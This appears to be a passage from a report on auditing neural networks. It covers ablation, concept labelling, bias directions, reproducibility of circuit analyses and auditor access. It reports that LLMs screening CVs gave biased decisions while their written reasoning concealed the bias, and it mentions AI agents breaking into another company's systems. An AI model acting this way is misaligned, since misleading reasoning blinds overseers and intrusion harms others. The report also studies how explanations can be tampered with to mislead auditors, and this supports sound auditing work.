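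*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) objected that all these studies ablated units in networks that were already trained. Their results can't show whether the networks needed selective units, since a network trained differently might do as well without them. This limitation matters for designers, but an auditor usually has to explain a network that already exists, and ablation is an appropriate test for that purpose.

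### When an ablation changes nothing

Testing neurons one at a time can miss their effect on a decision when two of them do the same job. Suppose the invented lender's network has an exact copy of its credit-use neuron, with the same weight of −5 into the output. For applicant A, both have an activation of 0.83 and the output is 0.002, a clear refusal. Switching off either neuron alone raises the output to only 0.10, so A is still refused and neither neuron seems to have decided the case. Switching off both raises the output to 0.88 and reverses the decision.

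Another neuron may also compensate when the first is switched off. Suppose that instead of a copy, the network has a backup neuron whose inputs are credit use, with a weight of 6, and the first neuron's activation, with a weight of −8. While the first neuron is active, the backup's activation is only 0.22. Switching off the first raises the backup to nearly 1, and the output rises only from 0.04 to 0.05. An auditor who recorded only the output would conclude that the first neuron was irrelevant. Recording the other activations would reveal the substitution.

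Overall accuracy can also hide the damage from removing a unit. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites work in which removing a selective unit lowered accuracy on some classes but raised it on others enough to leave the total unchanged. The classes that got worse did not always include the one the unit was selective for.

An ablation can also give the later layers a combination of activations that no real input produces, and the resulting mistakes may reflect that combination rather than the loss of the neuron's information. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with their average damaged their networks more than replacing them with zero. Their hidden units output zero whenever their inputs add up to a negative number, so zero was probably a common value for them. In a network where a unit is never near zero, zero could do more damage than the average. An auditor should therefore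 try several replacement values and report them all.

Testing neurons in groups solves the problem of exact copies, but a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 possible pairs and far more groups of three or more. The auditor therefore needs a way to choose which groups to test.

### How SemanticLens picks out suspects

SemanticLens, the labelling tool behind the aeroplane argument, chooses neurons by combining what they respond to with how much they contribute to a decision. Dreyer and colleagues use it for an audit in five steps:

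1. For each neuron, collect the images that activate it most (30 for ordinary photographs) and crop them to the part responsible.
2. Run the crops through a model such as CLIP, which turns pictures and text into lists of numbers in a shared space, so that a picture of a palm tree lies close to the words "palm tree". The average of the crops' lists becomes the neuron's position.
3. Write one list of valid concepts for the decision and one of spurious concepts, and place these words in the same space.
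4. Measure how closely each neuron matches each list.
5. Calculate each neuron's relevance to the decision.

The score in step 4 is:

alignment = largest value of (similarity to a concept − similarity to an empty prompt)

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. The empty prompt is a phrase such as "an image of" with nothing after it, and subtracting its similarity removes what any picture shares with any caption. Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.27 to "palm tree", 0.21 to "curved horns" and 0.22 to the empty prompt. If "palm tree" is its best match on the spurious list and "curved horns" is its best match on the valid one, its alignment is 0.05 with the spurious list and −0.01 with the valid list.

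In step 5, SemanticLens passes the network's score for a class backwards, layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons that contributed to it. In the simplest case, if two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a total score of 4, their relevances are 75 and 25 percent. A neuron with high relevance and a spurious match is suspect, and a person needs to look at any relevant neuron that matches neither list.

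Relevance divides the network's output score among its neurons. It doesn't show what the score would have been without a particular neuron, so auditors still have to test any neuron they suspect of carrying the decision.

### Oxen, carts and palm trees

Dreyer and colleagues first audited how a ResNet-50 network recognises an ox. The list of valid concepts included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the list of spurious ones included carts, palm trees, watermarks and "indian person". Neurons relevant to the network's decision matched several of the spurious concepts, probably because many training pictures show oxen working in fields.

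They then used an image generator to make pictures with no ox in them. The network rarely mistook pictures with only a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person for oxen, and its "ox" scores separated these pictures from those of real oxen with an AUC above 0.98. For pictures with all three, the AUC fell to 0.91 and "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time.

A comparison with a second network, VGG-16, is more convincing because a separate test confirmed a difference in behaviour predicted from the neurons. The audit had found that both networks used neurons for carts and savanna, but only ResNet-50 used one for palm trees. When the generated scene had palm trees instead of savanna, ResNet-50 reacted much more strongly than VGG-16.

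The neuron descriptions are less reliable than this success suggests. Dreyer and colleagues describe neuron 179 as responding to long-furred animals on green grass, but elsewhere they trace the Indian-person concept to neuron 179 in the same layer. The neuron may respond to both, or one of the numbers may be a misprint. An auditor would have to look at the neuron's images to find out.

The researchers also audited 26 other classes and found relevant neurons for background or spurious features in every one. These included snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". The last example could point to a fairness problem. But the overall result depends heavily on what they put in the valid lists. The list for "red fox" includes "running through snow" and the list for "honeycomb" includes "bees crawling over it". Snow therefore counts as a proper reason to recognise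 a fox but not a shovel. In a medical or credit audit, specialists should agree on the lists before anyone sees the neurons.

### Removing 40 neurons from a melanoma network

The same researchers audited a VGG-16 network trained to tell melanoma from other skin conditions. Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution), so the valid list contained phrases such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil". The spurious list covered rulers, plasters, hair, ink marks and reddened skin. They used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions for the shared space.

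The audit found neurons for rulers, blue plasters and red skin. Plasters and red skin were highly relevant to the answer "other", meaning no melanoma, while rulers were slightly more relevant to "melanoma". A network like this could miss a melanoma because the patient was wearing a plaster.

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they removed 40 neurons they had labelled as spurious from the 512 in the penultimate layer, without retraining the network. In the second, they used the neurons' top images to find the training photographs that contained rulers, plasters or red skin, and removed those photographs. They then pasted artificial versions of the artefacts onto random training images, so that the artefacts were no longer associated with one diagnosis, and retrained the network.

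Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean photographs, with the largest gain for melanoma, from 71.4 to 72.8 percent. An auditor who tested only clean photographs would have reported that removing the neurons had worked.

The researchers then pasted rulers and plasters into clean test photographs, and imitated red skin by blending each photograph with 30 percent of a uniform pinkish red. Only retraining greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to these artefacts. Removing 40 neurons reduced it slightly, and the red tint still lowered accuracy on photographs without melanoma by over 20 percentage points.

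The audit linked red skin to the answer "other", so a red tint should have made the network less likely to mistake a harmless mole for melanoma, but it made such mistakes more common. The most likely explanation is that tinting the whole photograph also changes the colour of the mole and so affects many neurons besides those labelled "red skin". That would also explain why removing the labelled neurons had so little effect.

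Examining the neurons helped the researchers form a specific suspicion about the fault, find the training photographs behind it and work out how to test for it. Removing those neurons was a poor way to fix the fault, because the network could still respond to the same colours and objects through the remaining 472 neurons. A regulator should therefore ask for the results of the artefact tests after a repair rather than accept a list of removed neurons.

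Retraining may also work less well in a clinic than in these tests, because the researchers used pasted artefacts both to retrain the network and to test it. The test set had no photographs of melanoma with a plaster or red skin, so they couldn't check on real cases whether a plaster still makes the network miss a melanoma.

### Removing a direction instead of neurons

In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), from the same institute, compared several repairs on faults they had planted themselves. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some melanoma photographs, a timestamp to some images of diseased digestive tracts, and extra brightness to some chest X-rays of enlarged hearts. Networks trained on these images learned to use the artefacts.

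The researchers represented an artefact as a direction calculated from examples with and without it. Directions were generally better than the best single neuron at picking out affected images. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on clean images, then their accuracy when the artefact appeared in every class.

| Repair | Skin, black circle | Digestive tract, timestamp | Chest X-ray, brightness |
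|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 28% | 97% / 62% | 81% / 44% |
| Remove the direction from every image | 82% / 59% | 83% / 92% | 72% / 76% |
| Remove it only when the artefact seems present | 87% / 60% | 97% / 92% | 81% / 76% |
| Fine-tune the network to ignore the direction | 86% / 76% | 97% / 96% | 82% / 79% |

Removing a direction without retraining worked much better here than removing 40 neurons did in the melanoma audit, although fine-tuning always gave the best result on affected images. Removing the direction from every image lowered scores on clean images by up to 14 points. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage", meaning that removing the artefact's direction also removes valid features that overlap with it. Limiting the removal to affected images avoided the damage, but this requires detecting the artefact in each new image.

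Unlike the researchers, who knew what they had planted, a hospital has to discover its own artefacts. Looking only at neurons might not be enough to find them. The extra brightness hardly showed up in a map of the chest X-ray network's neurons, but grouping heatmaps of individual decisions made it easy to find.

### Cleaner units from sparse autoencoders

A direction calculated from examples can only represent something that somebody already suspects. A sparse autoencoder can find directions without a list of suspects. It is a second network, trained to rewrite one layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. If h is the list of activations, the autoencoder calculates:

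f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + d

Training adjusts W, b, D and d to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|f|. The first term pushes ĥ to be an accurate copy of h, and the second pushes most of the numbers in f to zero. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a direction, and each number in f is the strength of one direction in the current input. The list f is usually much longer than h, so it can represent more concepts than there are neurons.

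Suppose two hidden neurons in the lender's network have activations of 0.8 and 0.4. An autoencoder has learned the direction (1, 0), which goes with certain postcodes, and the direction (0.6, 0.8), which goes with irregular income. It rewrites the activations as:

0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 0.4)

In the first neuron, 0.5 of the activation came from the postcode and 0.3 from irregular income, so switching it off would remove both. With the autoencoder, an auditor can remove only the postcode part, which leaves (0.3, 0.4), and see whether the decision changes.

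The new units need the same checks as neurons. Nobody has labelled them in advance, and some may still be polysemantic or duplicate each other. The copy ĥ is also never perfect, and what it leaves out could affect the decision. An auditor should replace h with ĥ in the network and count how many decisions change. If many do, the autoencoder's units don't account for the original network's decisions, however clear their labels are.

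Dreyer and colleagues say that SemanticLens could label both neurons and these units. Pahde and colleagues left using the units to remove medical artefacts for future work. In hiring, researchers have had better results by calculating a direction from labelled examples, which is simpler.

### Race and gender directions in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether language models treat job applicants differently by race and gender. They gave each model the same CVs with different names and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple version of the test, the models showed little bias.

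The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percent between groups. Any bias favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning justified these decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed the bias.

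To remove it, Karvonen and Marks calculated a race direction and a gender direction in each layer:

1. Run the model on a separate set of artificial examples, and average its activations for each of the two groups.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide by how much each activation normally varies. The result, scaled to length 1, is the direction.
3. Find each group's average position along the direction, and take the midpoint.
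4. When the model assesses a real candidate, move its activations to that midpoint.

If the two groups' average positions are 4 and 2, every candidate moves to 3. Plain ablation would move them all to 0, which may be far from any position the model normally produces. In early trials, zeroing the directions left Gemma-3, one of the models, unable to give valid answers.

With the midpoint method, the gap in interview rates was usually below 1 percent and never above 2.5 percent. On a test of general knowledge, two of the models lost less than 0.5 percent and the Gemma-3 models lost between 1 and 3.7 percent. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 percent.

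The method also worked when CVs had no names but mentioned a college. Some listed an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and others listed one at Georgetown or Emory. The models showed bias here too, and removing the race direction greatly reduced it. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also suggest prestige or region. But they had calculated the direction from examples unrelated to these colleges, so it is reasonable to conclude that the models were inferring race.

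These results are much better than those from removing neurons from the melanoma network, probably in part because the researchers edited a whole direction in every layer, while Dreyer and colleagues removed individual neurons from one layer. However, Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt on two smaller models that removed only about half of the racial bias and worked poorly when the prompts had a different format.

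An employer could use this test to show that race affected its model's decisions and that an edit removed most of the average effect. The test would provide little evidence about why the model rejected a particular candidate, or about the effects of age, disability and other characteristics for which nobody had calculated a direction. The employer would also need the model's activations, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally don't provide.

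### Proving what a network will decide

All the tests so far use a sample of inputs, so the network might behave differently on others. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, instead prove that a network gives the same answer for every input that meets a stated condition. They call such a condition φ a logical explanation of class c if at least one input meets it and:

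for every possible input x, if φ(x) is true, the network assigns x to c

The invented lender's network is small enough to do this by hand. It refuses a loan whenever its hidden neuron's activation is above 0.4, which gives this condition:

4 × credit use + 2 × missed payments > 2.6

Everyone who meets the condition is refused. Applicant A's total is 4.6. The condition also shows the trade-off between the two inputs, which many earlier methods could not express because they gave a separate range for each input. Such a method might produce "credit use above 60 percent and missed payments above 0.1", which is also true but leaves out many of the applicants the network would refuse.

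For a larger network, a program called a solver takes the network's arithmetic as logical formulas, together with one person's data and the statement that the network gives a different answer from the one it gave. These can't all be true, and the solver proves the contradiction. A second procedure then uses the proof to produce the explanation, which is a description of the person's data loosened as far as the procedure can while keeping the contradiction.

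Every ReLU neuron can be on or off, and the number of combinations the solver may have to check grows rapidly with the size of the network. Kolárik and colleagues reduce this number by using the activations for the person in question. The solver can try each neuron's state for that person first, or treat that state as fixed. If the state is fixed, the explanation has to include the condition that keeps it so. For example, if a neuron calculates 2x₁ + x₃ and is on for this person, the explanation gains the condition 2x₁ + x₃ > 0. The researchers prove that an explanation of the simplified network, combined with these conditions, is also valid for the original.

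On small networks that predict heart-attack risk, fixing neurons broadened the explanations. Explanations with every neuron fixed covered all the inputs that those with no neurons fixed did, apparently because the simpler problem was easier to generalise from.

The test networks were small, with 50 neurons in each hidden layer. They had up to 14 layers for images and up to 8 for two medical tasks, predicting heart-attack risk from 13 inputs and obesity from 15. The earlier method never finished on networks with more than four layers. The new methods handled much deeper networks, although some still ran out of time on image networks, and more did with 200 neurons per layer. Credit-scoring networks can be smaller. FICO's example had 15 hidden units, though it used tanh, which the solver would have to approximate.

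The guarantee covers only the network's answer for inputs that meet the condition. Other inputs may get the same answer or a different one. A valid proof could confirm that a network refuses everyone in certain postcodes without showing that the rule is lawful. The proof also doesn't depend on neuron labels, so it can't show that a neuron called "missed payments" is labelled correctly.

An auditor can also learn almost nothing from a valid explanation. The fastest version of the method usually produced explanations that didn't generalise at all. They proved only that the network gives this answer for this person's exact data, which anyone could learn by running it once. An auditor should therefore check how many other inputs an explanation covers.

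The proof also treats the network's numbers as exact, while real computers round them, so a deployed system could in principle give a different answer for inputs very close to the boundary. The explanations can be very long. Some of the formulas may take up megabytes, and an auditor would need another program to make them readable.

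## Whether a second auditor would reach the same account

Every test of a neuron's importance leaves some choices to the analyst. In the invented lender's network, two auditors replaced a neuron's activation with different values and so disagreed about whether it had decided applicant A's case. The best evidence so far suggests that such disagreements are normal, at least in the only model studied this way.

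### One model analysed 15,840 ways

Mahale studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a single task: completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Software for this kind of work searches for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections said to produce the behaviour. The analyst has to choose the settings, and Mahale varied seven of them:

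- what the search tries to optimise
- how it switches a component off
- which altered sentences it uses for comparison
- how it measures a circuit's performance
- the rule for how much to include in the circuit
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts.

Every option came from published software, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main study. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of options. In 8,279 of these, the inclusion rule yielded no circuit, so the remaining 7,561 produced a result.

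A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file under the AI Act's documentation rules. Each statement gave where in the model the behaviour mainly arises (early, middle or late layers) and whether few or many components are involved. Two analyses picked at random produced different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement, "early layers, many components", came from 41.1 percent of the analyses. The second most common, "late layers, few components", contradicts the first and came from 28.5 percent.

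A simpler version, meant for the person affected by a decision, stated only which part of the input mattered most. The disagreement was 39.5 percent, and it could hardly have exceeded 50 percent because there were only two possible answers.

The analyses appear to have found different mechanisms rather than described the same one in different words. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections, and two circuits were right and wrong on the same sentences barely more often than chance would predict from their accuracies.

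Standardising the settings reduced disagreement less than a regulator might hope. Fixing the performance measure had the largest effect of any single setting, lowering disagreement to 59.4 percent. Fixing any other setting alone lowered it by about three percentage points at most. Comparing only circuits of the same size, and leaving size out of the statement, lowered disagreement to about 27 percent.

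That last figure understates the disagreement. With size still in the statement, disagreement was between 34 and 58 percent at every size up to 2,000 connections, and zero at 5,000 and 10,000. Circuits that large include nearly every component, so even randomly drawn ones all gave the same statement. The zeros are therefore uninformative, but they lower the average.

Across all sizes, random circuits disagreed slightly less often than the real ones (67.7 percent), but only because the large random circuits could give just one answer. Among circuits of the same size, the real ones disagreed 27.5 percent of the time and the random ones 42.3 percent. The search does find something about the model, but not enough for two analysts to rely on each other's account.

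The study covers one small model and one task. It examines attention heads, which move information between words, and whole blocks of neurons, so it doesn't measure how often two analysts would disagree about individual neurons. More than half of the surviving results used the same performance measure, because the other measures were much more likely to yield no circuit. Mahale had planned to repeat the study on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when it appeared in August 2026.

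### A test for filing an explanation

Mahale proposes a rule that a certification body could apply without deciding which settings are right. The company lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns results into statements. It then runs the analyses and counts them. It may file a statement if:

largest share ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the tolerance, the share of analyses that may disagree with the most common statement. The company also reports how often two analyses disagree:

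disagreement = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

N is the number of analyses and n is the number that gave a particular statement. Suppose ten analyses of a lender's network split 5, 3 and 2 between "use of credit", "payment record" and "length of residence". The largest share is 0.50, and the disagreement is 1 − (20 + 6 + 2) ÷ 90, or 0.69. The loosest tolerance Mahale considers, 20 percent, would still require eight of the ten to agree, so the lender could not file "use of credit" as the reason. GPT-2's 41.1 percent also fails at that tolerance.

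A split of 8, 1 and 1 would pass at that tolerance, although two analyses picked at random would disagree 38 percent of the time. A regulator that wants a second auditor to reach the same account should therefore also limit how often two analyses can disagree.

The company could also make the test easier by listing few settings or writing vague statements. If the only possible statement is "the decision depends on the applicant's finances", every analysis will agree. To prevent this, the regulator should fix the form of the statement in advance and let an independent analyst add settings to the list. A statement that passes can still be false, because all the methods may share a flaw.

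### Two published accounts of the same network

Careful researchers can reach contradictory accounts, as in the two studies that Lan and colleagues use as a warning. Both studies examine small networks that learned to combine permutations, or reorderings, of a few objects. Five objects have 120 possible orders. The network receives two reorderings and must work out the effect of doing one after the other.

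*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from one trivial case. In its account, the neurons sort reorderings into groups, such as all those that move object 1 to position 5, and the network uses the groups to rule out wrong answers. Most of the evidence for the first account also fitted the second.

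The second team tested its account thoroughly. Removing every neuron that didn't follow the grouping pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. Targeted changes to the remaining neurons also had the predicted effects.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had correctly described properties of individual neurons, but neither had worked out exactly how the neurons combine to give the answer. Two audit reports can therefore describe individual neurons correctly and still give incompatible reasons for the decision.

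Their check was stricter than ablation. They wrote programs that use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. If the explanation leaves out something important, the program can't prove much. The grouping account never yielded a useful guarantee. The new account guaranteed nearly 100 percent accuracy for about half of 100 networks and nothing for the rest, many of which turned out to work differently from the explanation.

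Wu and colleagues also repeated the second team's targeted changes on a network that could not work the way the grouping account describes, and the results still pointed in the same direction. An auditor who repeats a company's experiment and gets the same result has confirmed the experiment, but the explanation may still be wrong. The proofs are better evidence when they succeed, but they may fail only because of how someone turned the explanation into a program.

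### Many explanations that fit equally well

More research reconciled those two accounts, but sometimes there may be no single account to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its outputs perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent ways to assign logical roles to its neurons, which gives over 45,000 explanations in total.

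As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't always leave just one, since several could be equally simple.

These were toy networks, and nobody can count every explanation of a large one. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

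Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a lender's network flags an application when exactly one of two address checks succeeds. One analyst says it tests for "at least one, but not both". Another says it tests for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two rules flag the same applications, and an applicant could use either. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations like these may be good enough if they predict what the network does and let someone change it.

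Disagreement between two explanations matters more when they would lead to different facts in a refusal letter, or when an engineer has to choose which neurons to modify. An auditor can find where the explanations' predictions differ and test the network there. If the predictions never differ on anything the audit covers, the company can report either explanation, as long as it doesn't claim to have found the only mechanism.

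### Reviewing the explanations themselves

Lan and colleagues want a permanent system for checking research on networks' internals. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and failed experiments on an online platform, and the community would develop guidelines from them. Software would trace each claim back to the evidence it depends on and, if somebody later disproved an assumption, warn everyone who follows the claims built on it. A hospital that relied on a published explanation would then hear about the problem without having to keep up with the research.

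One imagined audit examines a study of a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The study's claim is that certain components do the reasoning. The auditors check the data, the altered descriptions and the code, and they reproduce the main results. They find no problems until they look at the performance measure, which reflects only how likely the model is to answer "urgent".

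Some invented numbers show why that is a problem. A language model divides its probability among many words.

| | "Urgent" | "Not urgent" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before restoring the component | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After restoring the component | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The component has not helped the model choose between "urgent" and "not urgent", because "not urgent" is still one and a half times as likely. It looks important when auditors measure only the probability of "urgent", which has risen by more than half. In the imagined audit, the auditors compare the two answers directly, find that several components no longer look important, and reject the study's central claim. This fits Mahale's finding that the performance measure affects the final statement more than any other setting.

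One objection to the proposal is that it's too early to set standards while the field's methods keep changing. The reply is that the guidelines would be minimal and open to revision, and that some methods, such as searching for circuits, are likely to last. That seems reasonable, but the platform depends on researchers doing unglamorous checking for little reward, and its designers had not yet recruited any users. Until such a platform exists, a regulator will have to hire its own second analyst.

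### When the firm prefers one explanation

The analysts discussed so far had no stake in the answer, but a lender facing a discrimination claim does, and it usually also chooses the explanation method. An engineer looking for a fault wants the most informative explanation, while a lender that expects a challenge wants one that is hard to contest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this difference should determine whether anyone relies on post-hoc explanations.

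A firm can choose among many explanations of the same decision. Four standard methods gave clearly different explanations of one person's income prediction. On a public dataset of German loans, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. These can all be true, so a lender could tell an applicant that a higher income would have led to approval without mentioning that a different postcode would have too.

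The reference group matters as well. SHAP, a common method, divides a prediction among the inputs by comparing the person with a set of other people. A simplified version for applicant A, who uses 90 percent of the credit limit and scores 0.5 on missed payments, multiplies each difference from the group's average by the hidden neuron's weight:

| Reference group | Average credit use | Average missed payments | Contribution of credit use | Contribution of missed payments |
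|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy borrowers who pay on time | 0.85 | 0 | 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| All customers | 0.30 | 0.4 | 4 × 0.60 = 2.4 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |

Missed payments are the main reason when the comparison is with the first group, but credit use is the main reason when it is with the second. The lender can report whichever reason suits it without making an arithmetic error.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the firm's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination, because the examiner can compare refusal rates without any explanations. But it doesn't help an applicant who is owed a reason. Someone still has to check that the reason is true and that the firm didn't pick it from many others because it was harmless. The best protection against such selection is for a regulator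 to fix the method, its settings and the reference group before the firm knows which cases will be disputed.

### Changing a neuron's role without changing any decision

An engineer can manipulate labelled neurons, as with a chart of input contributions, even though the neurons are part of the network, because the same network can be written in more than one way. In the lender's network, the engineer can reverse the signs of the hidden neuron's input weights, its bias and its weight into the output, then change the output's bias from 2 to −3. Every applicant still gets exactly the same output.

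| | Original neuron | Rewritten neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to | Heavy use of credit | Light use of credit |
| Pushes the output towards | Refusal | Approval |
| Activation for applicant A | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Output for applicant A | 0.10 (refused) | 0.10 (refused) |
| Output with the activation set to 0 | 0.88 (approved) | 0.05 (refused) |
| Output with the activation set to its average | 0.44 (refused) | 0.44 (refused) |

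An auditor who sets the neuron's activation to 0 would conclude that the original neuron caused the refusal and that the rewritten one didn't. Replacing the activation with its average gives the same result for both, so that result is worth reporting too. Stating the neuron's whole role, including its effect on the output, also helps, because "heavy use pushes towards refusal" and "light use pushes towards approval" are easy to recognise as the same rule.

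Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, made similar changes to two small medical networks, reordering the hidden units and reversing the signs of half of them. A language model reading the weights described the same relationships as before, with nearly the same strengths, so a careful reader can still find them after this kind of rewriting.

Deliberate deception can mislead an auditor even further. Analysts sometimes infer a unit's role from an artificial picture that a program adjusts until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make these pictures depict almost anything. In one network, they altered the pictures for the whole final layer, while accuracy on real photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

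They doubt that such tampering is common, but they also found that in ordinary networks, an artificial picture of a cat and a real photograph of one tend to activate largely different units in the intermediate layers. The artificial picture is therefore weak evidence of how the network handles photographs, even when nobody has tampered with the network. Real inputs are a better test, provided that the auditor supplies them, because *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) found that slightly altering the images used to label neurons can also change the labels.

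### What access the auditor needs

*Access Denied* (2025) sets out four kinds of access, and each makes different checks possible.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to chosen inputs | Refusal rates by group; whether a stated counterfactual is true |
| Grey-box | Some of the internals, such as activations | Whether labels fit the units |
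| White-box | All the weights, and the ability to change them | Ablations; whether other settings give another account |
| Outside-the-box | Documents and internal evaluations | Which explanations the firm tried and discarded |

Black-box access can be enough to find out what a network does. Liu and Yang trained networks on simulated patients with brain haemorrhages and planted a relationship in some of the networks. They asked GPT-6 Astra, a leading language model, to find it. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted. It did as well with only the network's predictions as with the weights. In all six attempts on a biased network, it also found a group of patients whose risk the network underestimated.

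In those experiments, the answers came from the network, but a firm under investigation might report different ones. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this with 1,500 small classifiers. An automated auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the classifier's real answer to a query or its answer to a different input. Access to the classifier's internals was decisive for this task. For estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, more queries and computing power mattered more than access.

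The classifiers were tiny, and the auditor was trained on examples where the truth was known, which isn't possible in a real audit. Still, the two studies are compatible. Queries are enough to study behaviour if the auditor can trust the answers. Otherwise, the auditor should run the model on its own computers and check that it reproduces decisions the firm has already sent out, because the firm could hand over a network that would pass the audit and use a different one.

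*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a way for later auditors to verify the statistics a firm reports about its model, such as an approval rate. The firm and the auditors publicly choose a large sample, and the firm runs the model on it once. Later auditors then rerun only a small part of the sample. If catching a given error takes a sample of roughly 10,000 cases, each later auditor needs roughly 100. This would make later audits much cheaper, but it only verifies statistics. Testing the roles of neurons requires more access, because an auditor needs to see the activations and be able to change them.

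In practice, firms negotiate access, even after serious incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days to investigate seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. A bank's regulator should secure access by law or contract before anything goes wrong.

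### Whether fixing the roles in advance solves the problem

Bordt and colleagues think that a regulator unwilling to leave firms any discretion should forbid black boxes and favour models that are interpretable by design. Geirhos and colleagues similarly suggest building networks with enforced structure, after proving that artificial pictures can be a reliable guide to a unit only if the analyst already knows a good deal about the network.

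Designed roles remove most of the disagreement between auditors. Two auditors with the same network, applicant and FICO table of reasons will look up the same reasons. Equifax's method also gives one ranking once the lender has fixed the rule for calculating it. Neither auditor has to search for a circuit or pick a reference group.

Auditors can agree on reasons that are wrong. In FICO's example, the units that supply the reasons point to the opposite decision from the full score, and every auditor who followed the procedure would report the same misleading reasons. In a concept bottleneck model, two auditors could agree that a diagnosis rests on "irregular margin" while the exact score for that finding carries information about the hospital. Being able to test for both faults is an advantage over an unlabelled network, but auditors have to go beyond the prescribed procedure to do so.

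The firm can also still choose which network to use. Bordt and colleagues trained two different kinds of model on the same medical data. The models agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their explanations could differ considerably even for a person who got the same prediction from both. A lender could likewise train 20 networks with readable units and similar accuracy. If applicant A's main reason was "use of credit" in 12 of them, "payment record" in five and "length of residence" in three, each reason could be true of its own network, and the lender could choose the network whose reasons would attract the fewest complaints.

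An auditor who receives only the chosen network can't detect this. Before training anything, the lender should therefore write down how it will choose a network, for example by accuracy on a fixed set of past applicants. It should also keep the rejected networks so that the auditor can check that the lender followed its rule.

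## Whether doctors, applicants and overseers can use the explanation

Even when two auditors agree on an accurate explanation of a network's decision, it may not help anyone else. A doctor needs an explanation that helps her reject bad advice, and a refused applicant needs one that helps him challenge the refusal. Researchers have tested explanations on people, but mostly heatmaps and lists of influential inputs, so the evidence about labelled neurons is indirect.

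### Why agreement can look like accuracy

These studies measure three things that are easy to confuse. Trust is how reliable a person says the AI is, agreement is how often the person follows its advice, and accuracy is how often the person's final decision is right.

In an invented example, an AI suggests one of two diagnoses. Doctors follow its advice 70 percent of the time without an explanation and 90 percent of the time with one, whether or not the advice is correct.

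| Share of the AI's advice that is correct | Doctors' accuracy without explanations | Doctors' accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 62% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 30% | 10% |

The explanations make the doctors agree with the advice more often but don't help them tell good advice from bad. A study that used only correct advice would still report a gain of 20 points.

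*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* based that finding only on cases in which the AI's advice was correct. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired people's performance.

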